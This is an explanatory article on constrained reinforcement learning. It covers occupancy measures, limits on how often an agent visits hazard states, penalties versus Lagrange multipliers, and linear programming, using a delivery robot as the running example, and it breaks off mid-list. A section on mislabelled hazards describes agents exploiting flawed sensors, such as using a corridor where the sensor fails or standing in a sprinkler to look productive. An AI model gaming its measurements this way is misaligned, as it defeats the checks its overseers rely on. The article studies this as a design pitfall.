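# Specifying safe behavior through constraints on which states an agent visits

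## States, policies and how often each state is visited

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, typically a program that controls a robot or some other system, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The designer sets the reward as a number for each step, but some goals are hard to express this way. For example, a delivery robot should be quick and should also keep off wet floors most of the time, but nobody knows offhand how many seconds of delay are justified to avoid one step on a wet floor. The designer can instead keep the reward for speed unchanged and cap how often the robot may be on a wet floor. The usual way to define "how often" precisely is the occupancy measure, which is the expected share of time the agent spends in each state taking each action, with early steps counting more than late ones.

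### The decision process

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a starting distribution μ(s), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching s′ after taking action a in s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s, a) gives the agent's reward at each step.

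A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. It is stationary if those probabilities depend only on the current state, not on the time or what happened earlier. A deterministic policy gives one action in each state probability 1.

Rewards arrive over an endless run of steps, so some convention has to keep the total finite. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes each later step count less than the one before. The return of a run is the discounted sum

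r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

A robot works in a building with one wet corridor. It can be in state S (safe floor) or W (wet floor), and from either state the action "cut" leads to W and "go round" leads to S. A step in W earns a reward of 1, because the short way is faster, and a step in S earns 0.6. The robot starts in S, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it always goes round, it earns 0.6 at every step, and since the discount weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 10, its return is 6. If it always cuts, it earns 0.6 on the first step and 1 on each step after that, for a return of 0.6 + 9 = 9.6. A robot trained only to maximize this return will therefore learn to always cut, and will spend every step after the first on the wet floor.

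### Occupancy

The occupancy measure of a policy is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, … and the probabilities are those the policy produces from the given start. The factor (1 − γ) makes the entries add up to 1, so d is a probability distribution over pairs of state and action. Summing out the actions leaves the state occupancy d(s).

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) describes the weights as averaging out the time variable with a geometric distribution. To picture this, suppose the run has a 10% chance of ending after every step. Then d(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at the last step. The first step carries 10% of the weight, and the first ten steps together carry about 65%.

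Now let the robot cut with probability p at every step, whichever state it is in. It is never in W at t = 0, and at each later step it is in W with probability p. So

d(W) = 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) × p = 0.1 × 9 × p = 0.9p

and d(S) = 1 − 0.9p. Even a robot that always cuts has an occupancy of 0.9 in W, not 1, because of that first step on safe floor.

### What enters a state equals what leaves it

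Not every table of numbers that adds up to 1 is the occupancy measure of some policy. The robot can't spend time in W without having got there. To make this exact, take the state occupancy of s and split off the first step:

d(s) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + (1 − γ) [γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + …]

At any step after the first, the agent is in s because one step earlier it was in some s′, took some a′, and landed in s. So P(sₜ = s) is the sum, over all s′ and a′, of P(s | s′, a′) times the probability of s′ and a′ at step t − 1. Substitute that into the bracket, pull one factor of γ to the front, and start the clock one step earlier. What is left behind the γ is the occupancy measure again:

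Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

with the last sum over all s′ and a′. This is the flow equation, and there is one for each state. On the left is the time spent in s, all of which leaves s through one action or another. On the right is what enters: fresh starts, plus arrivals from everywhere else (and from s itself). The robot has two of them:

d(S, cut) + d(S, round) = 0.1 + 0.9 [d(S, round) + d(W, round)]

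d(W, cut) + d(W, round) = 0.9 [d(S, cut) + d(W, cut)]

For a robot that flips a fair coin to choose its action at each step, d(S) = 0.55 and d(W) = 0.45, each split evenly between the two actions. The second equation holds because 0.9 × (0.275 + 0.225) = 0.45.

The flow equations are linear in d, and the only other condition is that no entry is negative, so the solutions form a region with flat sides. The region is convex, meaning that the average of any two solutions is also a solution. It is also bounded, because adding up the flow equations over all states gives Σ d = (1 − γ) + γ Σ d, so the nonnegative entries must add up to 1, as *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a university course chapter, points out. Such a region is called a convex polytope, the general form of a polygon.

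So every policy gives a point of the polytope. The converse also holds, and it makes the polytope useful to a designer, who can pick the visit frequencies first and find the policy afterwards. Given a solution d, read off the policy by dividing:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ d(s, a′)

with the sum over all actions a′. In a state with zero occupancy the division fails, and any choice of action will do, since the agent never gets there. Why does this policy have exactly the occupancy d? Once the action probabilities are fixed, the flow equations have only the state occupancies as unknowns, one equation per unknown, and because γ is below 1 they have a single solution. The numbers in d solve them, and so do the true occupancies of the policy, so the two must agree.

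The same division works on the occupancy measure of a nonstationary policy. Suppose the robot flips a coin once before setting out, then always cuts if it lands heads and always goes round if it lands tails. Its occupancy in W is half of 0.9, or 0.45. Dividing gives a stationary policy that cuts from S with probability 1/11 and, once in W, always cuts again. This policy has the same occupancy measure as the coin-flip policy. *Linear Programming Methods* proves that such a stationary policy exists for any policy that depends only on the current state and the time. An older result, the Derman–Strauch lemma, covers policies with memory. It shows that for each of them, some memoryless policy has the same probabilities of state and action at every step. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) restate the lemma in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*. A designer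 concerned only with expected visits therefore needs to consider only stationary policies.

| Policy | d(S, cut) | d(S, round) | d(W, cut) | d(W, round) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go round | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Always cut | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Cut from S, go round from W | 0.526 | 0 | 0 | 0.474 | 7.89 |
| Fair coin at every step | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 7.8 |
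| Fair coin once, at the start | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 7.8 |

The robot's polytope is a triangle, and the first three rows are its corners. That is no accident: the corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. At a corner, at most as many entries can be positive as there are flow equations, which is one per state, so each visited state has room for just one action. (The robot has four deterministic policies and only three corners. Two of them go round from S and differ only in W, where neither ever sets foot.)

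### Return is linear in occupancy

Expected return is a sum over time of the expected reward at each step. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, the order of summation doesn't matter, so one can collect the terms by state and action instead of by step:

(1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

The expected return is a weighted sum of the occupancy measure's entries, so it depends on the policy only through that measure. For the robot that cuts with probability p, the right-hand side is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9p) + 1 × 0.9p = 0.6 + 0.36p, and dividing by 0.1 gives a return of 6 + 3.6p. The last two rows of the table have the same return because they have the same d(W) and the robot's reward depends only on where it is.

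Finding the best policy is a linear program, the problem of maximizing a weighted sum under linear conditions. A linear function on a polytope takes its maximum at a corner, possibly along with other points, so some deterministic policy is always among the best.

The return is linear in d but not in the policy. If the robot cuts with probability q from S and u from W, the flow equations give the ratio d(W) = 0.9q / (1 + 0.9(q − u)), which simplifies to 0.9p when q and u both equal p. The relation is much more complicated with neural networks. Milosevic and Scherf call the map from a network's parameters to its occupancy measure "highly non-convex", so training by small improvements can get stuck at a local optimum, even though the problem is simple in terms of d.

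### A limit and a penalty

The identity above holds for any bounded function of state and action, not only for the reward. Give each pair a cost c(s, a) as well, and the expected cost is also linear in d. The constrained Markov decision process is the problem

maximize Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) subject to Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ D

over all d in the polytope, with one such inequality for each kind of cost. To limit visits, mark some states as unsafe (the hazard set) and let c be 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The inequality then caps the occupancy of the hazard set at D. With W as the hazard set and the same coin at every step, it says 0.9p ≤ D.

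The per-step penalty uses the same ingredients in another way:

maximize Σ d(s, a) [r(s, a) − λ c(s, a)]

where λ is the fixed charge for each step in a hazard state. The designer sets a frequency in the first problem and a price in the second.

A limit makes a flat cut through the polytope. The cut can create new corners partway along the old edges, where the policy has to randomize, so a deterministic policy may no longer be good enough. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove, under mild conditions and for total costs without discounting, that with J constraints a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies is optimal, and they credit earlier work with similar results for discounted problems. Conditions on d can also be curved, for instance when they keep d close to the occupancy measure of a trusted policy.

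The factor (1 − γ) is easy to drop when converting between formulas. *Linear Programming Methods* caps the total discounted cost at D, then rewrites this as a cap of D on the state-action frequencies, without the factor. At γ = 0.9, this omission makes the limit ten times looser.

### From queues to density constraints

Limits of this kind were used before machine learning adopted them. In *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, Altman and Shwartz (1991) credit Derman, and Hordijk and Kallenberg, with solving the constrained problem by linear programming when there are finitely many states and actions. They extend the method to countably many, with a queueing network as an application. Their frequencies are long-run averages without discounting, so the robot that cuts with probability p is on the wet floor a fraction p of the time, and the first step no longer matters. The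 standard reference, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), covers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. One objective is maximized and the others become inequality constraints. These constraints could express safety requirements, but they typically expressed a network operator's service targets.

A second line of work comes from control theory, which mostly deals with continuous motion. To prove that a system settles down, engineers find a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that falls along every path. *A dual to Lyapunov's stability theorem* (Rantzer, 2001) uses a density instead. The density measures how thickly a substance would collect at each point if it appeared everywhere in the space and drifted along the system's paths. If the density stays bounded everywhere except at the target, almost all paths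 lead to the target. Rantzer explains the duality with a shipping problem in which three places produce goods and a fourth consumes them. One can add up the total cost by place of origin, using the cost of delivering each unit, or by road, using the traffic on each road and its price. The two totals agree for the same reason that expected return equals reward weighted by occupancy.

Rantzer used the density to prove stability, and Chen and Ames (2019) put limits on the density in *Duality between density function and value function*. They argued that requirements such as staying clear of an area or keeping a road below its capacity are hard to express through the value function (the expected return, or cost, from each state onward) but easy to express as bounds on the density of states. They tried this on a simulated robot, simulated traffic and a real Segway.

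That method needs a full model of how the system moves. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, dropped this requirement and learned from experience. They set separate lower and upper bounds on the density of each state. Their opening example is a fleet of electric vehicles in Manhattan, where each charging station has room for a limited number of vehicles at once. Their density leaves out the factor (1 − γ), so the robot's wet floor would have a density of 9p where its occupancy is 0.9p. A designer who uses a threshold from their paper therefore has to convert it.

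Qin and colleagues make an only partly convincing case that density constraints are a departure from constrained Markov decision processes. They argue that the designer no longer has to invent and tune a cost function, since a density has a plain physical meaning. But a cost function that is 1 in the hazard set and 0 elsewhere is easy to specify, and they concede that it works well for limiting visits to a single state. Their main objection is to the number of inequalities. When every state has its own bound, the older methods need a cost function and a value function for each, and a continuous space has infinitely many states. With only a few hazard states, the two formulations are equivalent.

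Later work has mostly treated cost limits and density limits as one family. De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, handle both in a single framework and add bounds on actions and on transitions. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write safety as linear limits on occupancy in runs of fixed length. They use a separate distribution for each step instead of a discounted average, and recover the policy by the same division. They also require that, with high probability, every policy the agent tries while learning meets the limits, not just the final one. To guarantee this, their main algorithms must start from a policy already known to meet the limits with a margin.

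## Deciding which states to count and how much to allow

All of these methods take the limit as given. Someone still has to decide what counts as a bad event, whether the action matters as well as the state, how to add up the visits, and how many to allow.

### What to count

In a project at the game company Ubisoft, Roy, Girgis and colleagues trained video game characters to reach a goal while respecting rules about how they moved (*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Each rule has a zero-one cost, like the one for the robot's wet floor, and the designer sets a maximum rate. In the smaller of two maps, the character could be in lava on at most 1% of steps, over the speed limit on 1%, low on energy on 1%, looking away from a marker on 10%, and off the ground on 40%.

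Low energy is a feature, meaning a condition on one variable, rather than a place. Its hazard set contains every state where energy is low, wherever the character stands. Qin and colleagues use both places (charging stations) and features (a low battery and a hot motor). A feature is usually easier to write down than a list of states, and it keeps its meaning when the map changes.

Counting in zeros and ones ignores severity, so a motor one degree too hot counts the same as one fifty degrees too hot. A graded cost would distinguish the two, but designers don't know offhand what total is acceptable. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier team that had to train an agent without constraints first to see what range the costs fell in. A designer who cares about severity can instead set several limits on zero-one costs, such as at most 10% of steps above 80 degrees and at most 0.1% above 100.

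### States alone, or states with actions

Wet floor is bad for the robot whatever it does there, so counting visits is enough. Other harms depend on the action. De Cooman and Suykens trained an agent to cross a grid beside a cliff, with two unstable squares and two ridges that were hard to cross sideways. They capped visits to the unstable squares, but on the ridges they penalized only sideways moves. Capping visits to the ridges would have discouraged harmless up-and-down moves too. They note that bounds on state-action pairs could have had a similar effect to the penalty.

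Counting actions as well as states can help a lot, but it doesn't always. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained policies to stay close to the occupancy measure of a trusted policy. In a traffic simulation, the trusted policy scored −2.28 (in thousands), matching states alone gave −2.18, and matching both states and actions gave −1.15. In a pandemic simulation, matching states alone did slightly better than matching both.

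De Cooman and Suykens bound the share of visits to a state in which the agent takes a given action. For the robot, "when on wet floor, go round at least half the time" becomes d(W, round) ≥ 0.5 d(W), which is still linear in d. This rule applies however rarely the robot visits W, whereas a cap on d(W, cut) hardly constrains its choice there if visits are rare.

### One limit for the set, or one for each state

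Suppose a warehouse floor has twenty wet cells and the designer limits the robot to 1% of its time in each. The robot may then spend up to 20% of its time on wet floor. If the designer meant 1% in total, each cell's limit would have to be 0.05%, though a single 1% limit on the whole set would be better. The total allowed by per-cell limits also depends on how finely the map is divided. If each wet cell is split into four and every new cell gets the same 1% limit, the total rises to 80%.

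Separate limits make sense when one place can't substitute for another. Qin and colleagues' street map of Manhattan has 137 charging stations, and spare room at one doesn't help a vehicle queuing at another. For a simulated Mars rover crossing a dangerous area, they set a single limit on the total time it spent there.

When every state has a limit, De Cooman and Suykens require the upper bounds to add up to at least 1 and the lower bounds to at most 1, because occupancies add up to 1. They add that this does not guarantee that any policy can meet the limits. For example, if the robot's safe floor is capped at 0.05 and the wet floor is uncapped, the upper bounds add up to 1.05, but no policy complies because the first step alone gives the safe floor an occupancy of 0.1.

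Such a mistake can show up in training. Solvers typically enforce a limit by penalizing each visit, and they increase the penalty, called the multiplier, for as long as the policy is over the limit. Roy and colleagues tried this with an impossible rule that the agent must never touch the ground. The multiplier kept growing and performance collapsed, even though they replaced the rule with a feasible one for the last quarter of training. Rescaling the multipliers so that they and the reward's weight sum to 1 prevented the collapse.

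### Upper and lower bounds

An upper bound on the time an agent spends in one set of states is also a lower bound on the time it spends in all the others, so "look away at most 10% of the time" and "look at the marker at least 90% of the time" are the same limit. Lower bounds on particular states are useful for specifying duties. Qin and colleagues simulated delivery vans that had to pass each service point often enough to collect its packages. Ordinary reinforcement learning sent the vans straight to the shipping center. They used both upper and lower bounds for a drone spraying pesticide, because some fields needed a minimum dose and every field had a maximum.

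A lower bound can also stop an agent from giving up on its task to stay within its limits. When Roy and colleagues imposed all five upper limits, their character obeyed them but never learned the navigation task. After they added a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of episodes (separate runs of the task), it learned the task while obeying the limits.

### How to add up the visits

Occupancy is a share of discounted time, while many papers limit a discounted total. With γ = 0.99, the discount weights add up to 100, so an occupancy of 0.01 means one expected discounted visit. If runs stop after 100 steps, the weights add up to only 63.4, so dividing a total by 63.4 gives the occupancy.

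Discounting also gives late violations very little weight. At γ = 0.99, a visit at step 500 counts 0.7% as much as a visit at step 0. An agent could avoid the hazard set for 459 steps, then stay in it forever, and still meet a limit of 1%.

This can happen even with a stationary policy. Suppose γ is again 0.9 and the robot's wet-floor occupancy is limited to 0.09. One policy that meets the limit cuts with probability 0.1 at every step. Another cuts from safe floor with probability 1/91 and, once on wet floor, never leaves. Both have an occupancy of exactly 0.09 and a return of 6.36, so the discounted problem doesn't favor either one.

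| Way of counting | Cuts with probability 0.1 | Rarely enters, never leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy of W | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Expected discounted visits | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected share of wet steps in a 100-step run | 9.9% | 39% |
| Long-run share of wet steps | 10% | 100% |
| 100-step runs with at least one wet step | over 99.9% | 67% |

Adding a rule that the robot must go round at least half the time when it is on wet floor excludes the second policy. Any stationary policy that meets both conditions spends at most about 11% of its time on wet floor in the long run.

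A limit on the long-run average would also exclude it, but that average ignores any finite stretch of time. A robot that spends its first thousand steps on wet floor and the rest of its life on dry floor has a long-run average of 0. For tasks that end, the unweighted share of steps is easier to defend. Roy and colleagues define their rates with discounting, but in practice they take an unweighted average over a batch of recent steps. A designer can also discount costs more slowly than rewards. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the two separate discount factors. Reward and cost then depend on different occupancy measures, so the simple linear program no longer covers both.

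The unit can also be the whole run. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the zero-one costs to a method for fine-tuning language models and counts violations per run. The paper applies the method to a grid with lava, to driving and to mathematical reasoning. The limit on lava is 0.01, the same number as in the video game, but here it means one run in a hundred. In runs of 100 steps, a limit of 1% of steps would let every run include a step in lava.

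### Choosing the number

A limit only changes the result if it lies between the lowest occupancy any policy can reach and the occupancy of the best unconstrained policy. For the robot's wet floor, these are 0 and 0.9. The lowest occupancy can be above 0. De Cooman and Suykens barred a pendulum from one quadrant of its range and still saw visits there, because some runs started in or near it. If 5% of runs start in the hazard set and leaving takes ten steps, then at γ = 0.99 the occupancy can't fall below 0.0048, which is almost half of a 1% limit.

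Within that range, the designer has to base the limit on something outside the model: the capacity of a charging station, the rate of incidents an operator accepts, or the record of the system being replaced. The limit should be a rate the designer would be content with in practice, since an optimal policy normally visits the counted states as often as the limit allows.

It is also hard to measure whether an agent meets a very small limit. In their larger map, Roy and colleagues set the lava limit at 0.1% and adjusted the multiplier using batches of 5,000 steps. A policy exactly at the limit would average five lava steps per batch. If the steps were independent, that count would typically vary by about two either way. Lava steps tend to cluster, which makes the count even noisier.

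### Other forms of constraint

A limit on expected visits is one way to write a safety requirement. Wachi and colleagues list seven common forms for runs of a fixed length, where c is the cost of a step and ξ is the threshold.

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | The expected discounted sum of c is at most ξ |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | The same, with c = 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere |
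| Joint chance constraint | The probability of entering an unsafe state at any time is at most ξ |
| Expected cost per step | At each step t, the expected c is at most ξₜ |
| Total cost in every run | With probability 1, the discounted sum of c is at most ξ |
| Cost at every step, fixed threshold | With probability 1, c is at most ξ at each step |
| Cost at every step, changing threshold | With probability 1, c is at most ξₜ at each step |

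A limit on the number of visits uses the second row, with ξ as a total instead of a share. The second row can also replace the third, because the undiscounted expected number of visits is never smaller than the probability of at least one visit. For example, allowing 0.01 expected visits per 100-step run is enough to keep 99% of runs free of any visit, but this limit is 0.01% of steps, a hundred times stricter than 1% of steps.

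Wachi and colleagues advise choosing a constraint by the level of safety the problem requires. With constraints that must hold with probability 1, the agent is usually safer but earns less reward. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. A constraint on the average would be wrong for that rule, because one mistake breaks the glass.

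### When the label is wrong

This arithmetic covers only the states the system records as hazardous. If the robot's state description has no variable for moisture, a wet corridor and a dry one count as the same state, and the designer can only limit visits to the corridor as a whole. The agent also needs to be able to detect the hazard. Roy and colleagues gave their character 25 downward-looking sensor readings so that it could tell where the lava was. An agent that can't perceive the hazard can comply only by avoiding the whole area, and if the task leads through that area, the limit may be impossible to meet.

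The effect of random sensor errors on recorded occupancy can be calculated. If the sensor misses 30% of wet steps, a recorded occupancy of 0.09 means a true occupancy of about 0.13. If it also raises a false alarm on 10% of dry steps, even a robot that never touches wet floor records 0.1, so no policy can meet a limit below 0.1.

Errors tied to particular states are more serious, because training for reward steers the policy toward those states. Suppose the building has two wet corridors and the sensor in one fails. The robot can then use that corridor all day without recording a visit. In a test environment used by Laidlaw and colleagues, a robot has to water tomatoes, but every tomato appears watered when the robot stands in a sprinkler. Trained on what it observed, the robot scored 2.35 on actual watering, against 5.86 for the trusted policy. That was an error in the reward, but a limit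 on dry tomatoes would fail the same way if it used the same observation.

A designer can notice this when the recorded rate stays within the limit but a separate measure of harm, such as falls or repair bills, does not improve, or when visits become concentrated in states the earlier policy seldom entered. Checking the labels once, before training, is not enough, so someone has to check them again on a sample of the states the new policy visits. In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, the flawed reward correlated with the true one on the trusted policy's data, yet true performance dropped sharply after training on the flawed reward.

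### Do limits save tuning?

The main practical argument for limits is that the designer doesn't have to search for the right penalties. Roy and colleagues tested this by training characters with fixed penalties, using seven sizes for each. With one rule (looking at the marker), every size was enough to satisfy it. With two rules, 2 of 49 combinations gave a character that obeyed both and navigated well. With three, none of 343 did. According to *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties throughout deep learning, penalties are hard to choose because they set only an exchange rate between quantities in different units, and the right rate changes with the task. A limit is set in the units of the desired outcome itself.

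Laidlaw and colleagues write that constrained reinforcement learning "simply shifts the difficulty" from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights, and they cite Roy and colleagues among their examples. They make this claim in a single sentence and don't test it.

They are mostly wrong about weights, because the solver finds the multipliers and the designer never has to choose them. The comparison with grid search is not quite fair, since trying seven sizes per penalty is coarse and a smarter search would do better, as Roy and colleagues partly concede. But each added rule still multiplies the number of combinations to search, while a limit adds only one number, which people can discuss and check by counting.

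Some tuning moves into the solver. Between their two maps, Roy and colleagues lowered the multipliers' learning rate by a factor of 600. They also cut the lava limit from 1% to 0.1% and the required success rate from 99% to 80%, which fits poorly with their claim of "minimal to no tuning". Girgis and colleagues found that under a common way of combining reward and costs in their method, changing one multiplier can alter the effective weight of the other constraints. These are problems for whoever builds the solver, and better algorithms can reduce them.

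The objection is right about constraints. The solver can find the right penalty for stepping on wet floor, but only someone who knows the building can identify wet floor as the thing to limit, and the constraints don't limit any harm that nobody listed.

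## Choosing between a limit on visits and a penalty per step

Suppose the building's manager accepts a wet-floor occupancy of 0.09 for the delivery robot. The designer can impose that number as a limit, or look for a penalty per wet step that produces it. To compare the two, it helps to multiply returns by 1 − γ = 0.1, which turns a return into an average reward per step. A step in S earns 0.6 and a step in W earns 1, so the average is

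0.6 d(S) + d(W) = 0.6 + 0.4 d(W)

With no limit, the robot always cuts, so d(W) is 0.9 and the average is 0.96. With the limit, the best possible average is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.636, and the robot can reach it by cutting with probability p = 0.1 at every step.

Now remove the limit and charge λ for each wet step. The average becomes

0.6 + (0.4 − λ) d(W)

At λ = 0.39 the gain from a wet step is still larger than the penalty, so the best policy is to always cut, while at λ = 0.41 the penalty is larger and the best policy is to never cut. At exactly 0.4 every policy scores 0.6, so the penalized reward doesn't favor the wanted policy, which cuts one time in ten, over any other. No fixed penalty therefore selects that policy.

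*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with lower bounds. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third place, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in the third place and a bonus for each step in a region. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent returns to the third place every other step. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both are exactly 1, all policies earn the same reward. The policy that solves the original problem flips a fair coin in every state, and no choice of bonuses makes it the only optimal policy.

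### The multiplier is a penalty that the solver finds

A solver for the limited problem also works with a price per visit. Take the constrained problem with limit D and subtract a charge for going over the limit:

L(d, λ) = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − λ [Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) − D]

This is the Lagrangian, and λ, which can't be negative, is the multiplier. Rearranging gives

L(d, λ) = Σ d(s, a) [r(s, a) − λ c(s, a)] + λD

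For a fixed λ, the last term is constant, so maximizing L over d is the same problem as training with a per-step penalty of λ.

Call the maximum g(λ). If a policy meets the limit, the bracket in the first formula is zero or negative, so L is at least the policy's true reward. Hence g(λ) is never below the best reward available within the limit, whatever λ is. The solver looks for the λ that brings this upper bound down as far as possible. For the robot,

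g(λ) = 0.96 − 0.81λ when λ ≤ 0.4, and 0.6 + 0.09λ when λ ≥ 0.4

g is lowest at λ = 0.4, where it equals the best average under the limit, 0.636. These two values are equal in any linear program that has a solution, so there is no "duality gap". Calvo-Fullana and colleagues credit Paternain and coauthors with showing that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap either, even though the return is not a concave function of the policy.

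The designer chooses D, and the solver computes the multiplier λ. The multiplier also measures how much the average reward would rise if the limit were loosened. For example, raising the robot's limit from 0.09 to 0.10 would raise its average reward by 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. De Cooman and Suykens prove that the multiplier is zero unless the policy is exactly at the limit, and that it goes to infinity if no policy can comply.

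The right multiplier, 0.4, isn't enough to determine a policy, because every policy maximizes L at that value. The solver also has to enforce the limit on visits and, when the multiplier is positive, require the policy to reach that limit exactly.

### When a limit and a penalty agree

Any policy that is optimal under a penalty is also optimal under a limit set to its own frequency of hazard visits. If another policy visited hazards no more often and earned more reward, it would have scored better under the penalty too. A penalty therefore yields the most reward possible at the resulting visit frequency, but the designer doesn't choose that frequency.

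The reverse holds only at the corners of the polytope. If a policy is the sole optimum under some penalty, it is at a corner and is therefore deterministic. A limit can require any frequency between two corners. This matters more when the corners are far apart. The robot has only one real choice, so its penalized occupancy jumps from 0.9 to 0 as the penalty rises. In a building with fifty wet corridors, each saving a different amount of time, the robot would take only the corridors where the saving exceeds the penalty. The occupancy would fall in many small steps as the penalty rose, and some penalty would bring it close to the target.

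Ties also disappear if the objective rewards randomness, as many learning algorithms do to encourage exploration. Suppose the robot earns, at every step, 0.05 times the entropy of its action probabilities (a measure of how random they are). Its best policy then cuts with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp[0.9 (λ − 0.4) / 0.05])

A penalty of 0.4 gives p = 0.5, 0.522 gives p = 0.1, and 0.6 gives p = 0.03. The right penalty now exists, but 0.522 is hard to guess, and the value changes with the weight on entropy. More generally, according to *Position*, the correct coefficients recover the constrained solution in a convex problem, and do so uniquely if the objective is strictly convex.

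*Position* also compares the search for a penalty with the search for a step size, which controls how fast a solver adjusts its multiplier. It tests the same 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, in both roles when training a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class must be at least 70%. As step sizes, 15 of them brought the average to within a percentage point of 70%. None did so as penalties. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. Among the penalties that met the requirement, the one that came closest to 70% gave an accuracy of 74%, compared with 84% with a multiplier. *Position* concedes that a finer search would probably find a penalty that works, but argues that a poor penalty changes the problem being solved, whereas a poor step size only slows the solution.

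A penalty that works in one environment may not work in another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for fixed penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The largest penalty that kept at least 75% of the unpenalized return was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two.

### Optimal policies use the whole allowance

With a limit, the designer knows how often to expect visits. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every policy that is optimal without the limit would break it, then every optimal policy under the limit reaches it exactly. Their theorem covers finite, discounted problems in which at least one policy satisfies the limit.

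The proof uses only the geometry of occupancy measures. Suppose the best compliant policy had some allowance left. An unconstrained optimum earns more but exceeds the limit. The polytope of occupancy measures is convex, so some policy has a measure that mixes a small share of the optimum's with the compliant policy's. Reward and cost are linear in the measure, so this policy earns more than the compliant one, and its cost stays within the limit if the share is small enough. This contradicts the assumption that the compliant policy was the best. For example, a robot with a wet-floor occupancy of 0.05 averages a reward of 0.62. Mixing in 4.7% of the always-cut policy's measure raises the occupancy to 0.09 and the reward to 0.636.

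So anyone who wants a margin for measurement error has to subtract it from the limit first. For the robot, lowering the limit to 0.07 reduces average reward by 0.008. If a trained policy stays well below its limit, either the limit never mattered or training stopped short of the optimum. The designer didn't choose the extra margin in either case, and further training may remove it. With several limits, the same argument shows that an optimal policy is at the limit for at least one of them, but not necessarily for all of them.

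The theorem is about all stationary policies, but Fan and colleagues show that it also holds for neural networks that can match the best constrained return. They note that training may still stop at a worse local solution. They propose a training method that improves reward while holding cost steady and adds a push toward the limit from either side. On one simulated navigation task, it earned more reward than two other methods, which settled well below the limit. The push increases hazard visits whenever the policy is under the limit, even if those visits earn nothing, so a designer should first check that the unconstrained optimum breaks the limit.

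### Solving a small problem by linear programming

When the designer knows the transition probabilities and can list the states, a linear program gives the exact answer. There is one variable d(s, a) for each state and action, one flow equation for each state and one inequality for each limit. For the robot, the program is

maximize 0.6 [d(S, cut) + d(S, round)] + d(W, cut) + d(W, round)

subject to

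d(S, cut) + d(S, round) = 0.1 + 0.9 [d(S, round) + d(W, round)]

d(W, cut) + d(W, round) = 0.9 [d(S, cut) + d(W, cut)]

d(W, cut) + d(W, round) ≤ 0.09

with all four variables nonnegative. The solver returns the occupancies and a multiplier for each limit. Dividing each d(s, a) by d(s) then gives the policy.

A solver that moves from corner to corner will not return the robot that cuts with probability 0.1 at every step, because that policy is in the middle of an edge. At one end of the edge, the robot cuts from safe floor with probability 10/91 and always goes round from wet floor. At the other end, it cuts from safe floor with probability 1/91 and then never leaves the wet floor, which is the policy that looked bad in the long run in the previous section. All three policies score 0.636, so a designer has to check which policy the solver returned. The earlier rule about going round from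 wet floor at least half the time excludes the second of these ends. Both ends randomize in only one state, which fits the textbook result in *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) that with L limits the optimal policy randomizes in up to L states.

De Cooman and Suykens write out the program's dual in full. Its variables are a value for each state and a penalty for each limit. For the robot, the penalty is 0.4, which lowers the reward in W to 0.6, the same as in S, so both states have a value of 6. The dual's total is 0.1 × 6 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.636. This equals the first program's total, so a reviewer can confirm that the policy is optimal without solving anything again.

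### Learning the prices by trial

The flow equations can't be written without the transition probabilities. When these are unknown, Qin and colleagues alternate between training a policy and correcting two multipliers for each state. The multiplier σ₊(s) is a penalty for the state's upper bound, and σ₋(s) is a bonus for its lower bound.

1. Set all multipliers to zero, start with a random policy and collect some runs.
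2. Replace the reward r(s, a) with r(s, a) + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s).
3. Train a policy on the adjusted reward with any standard algorithm.
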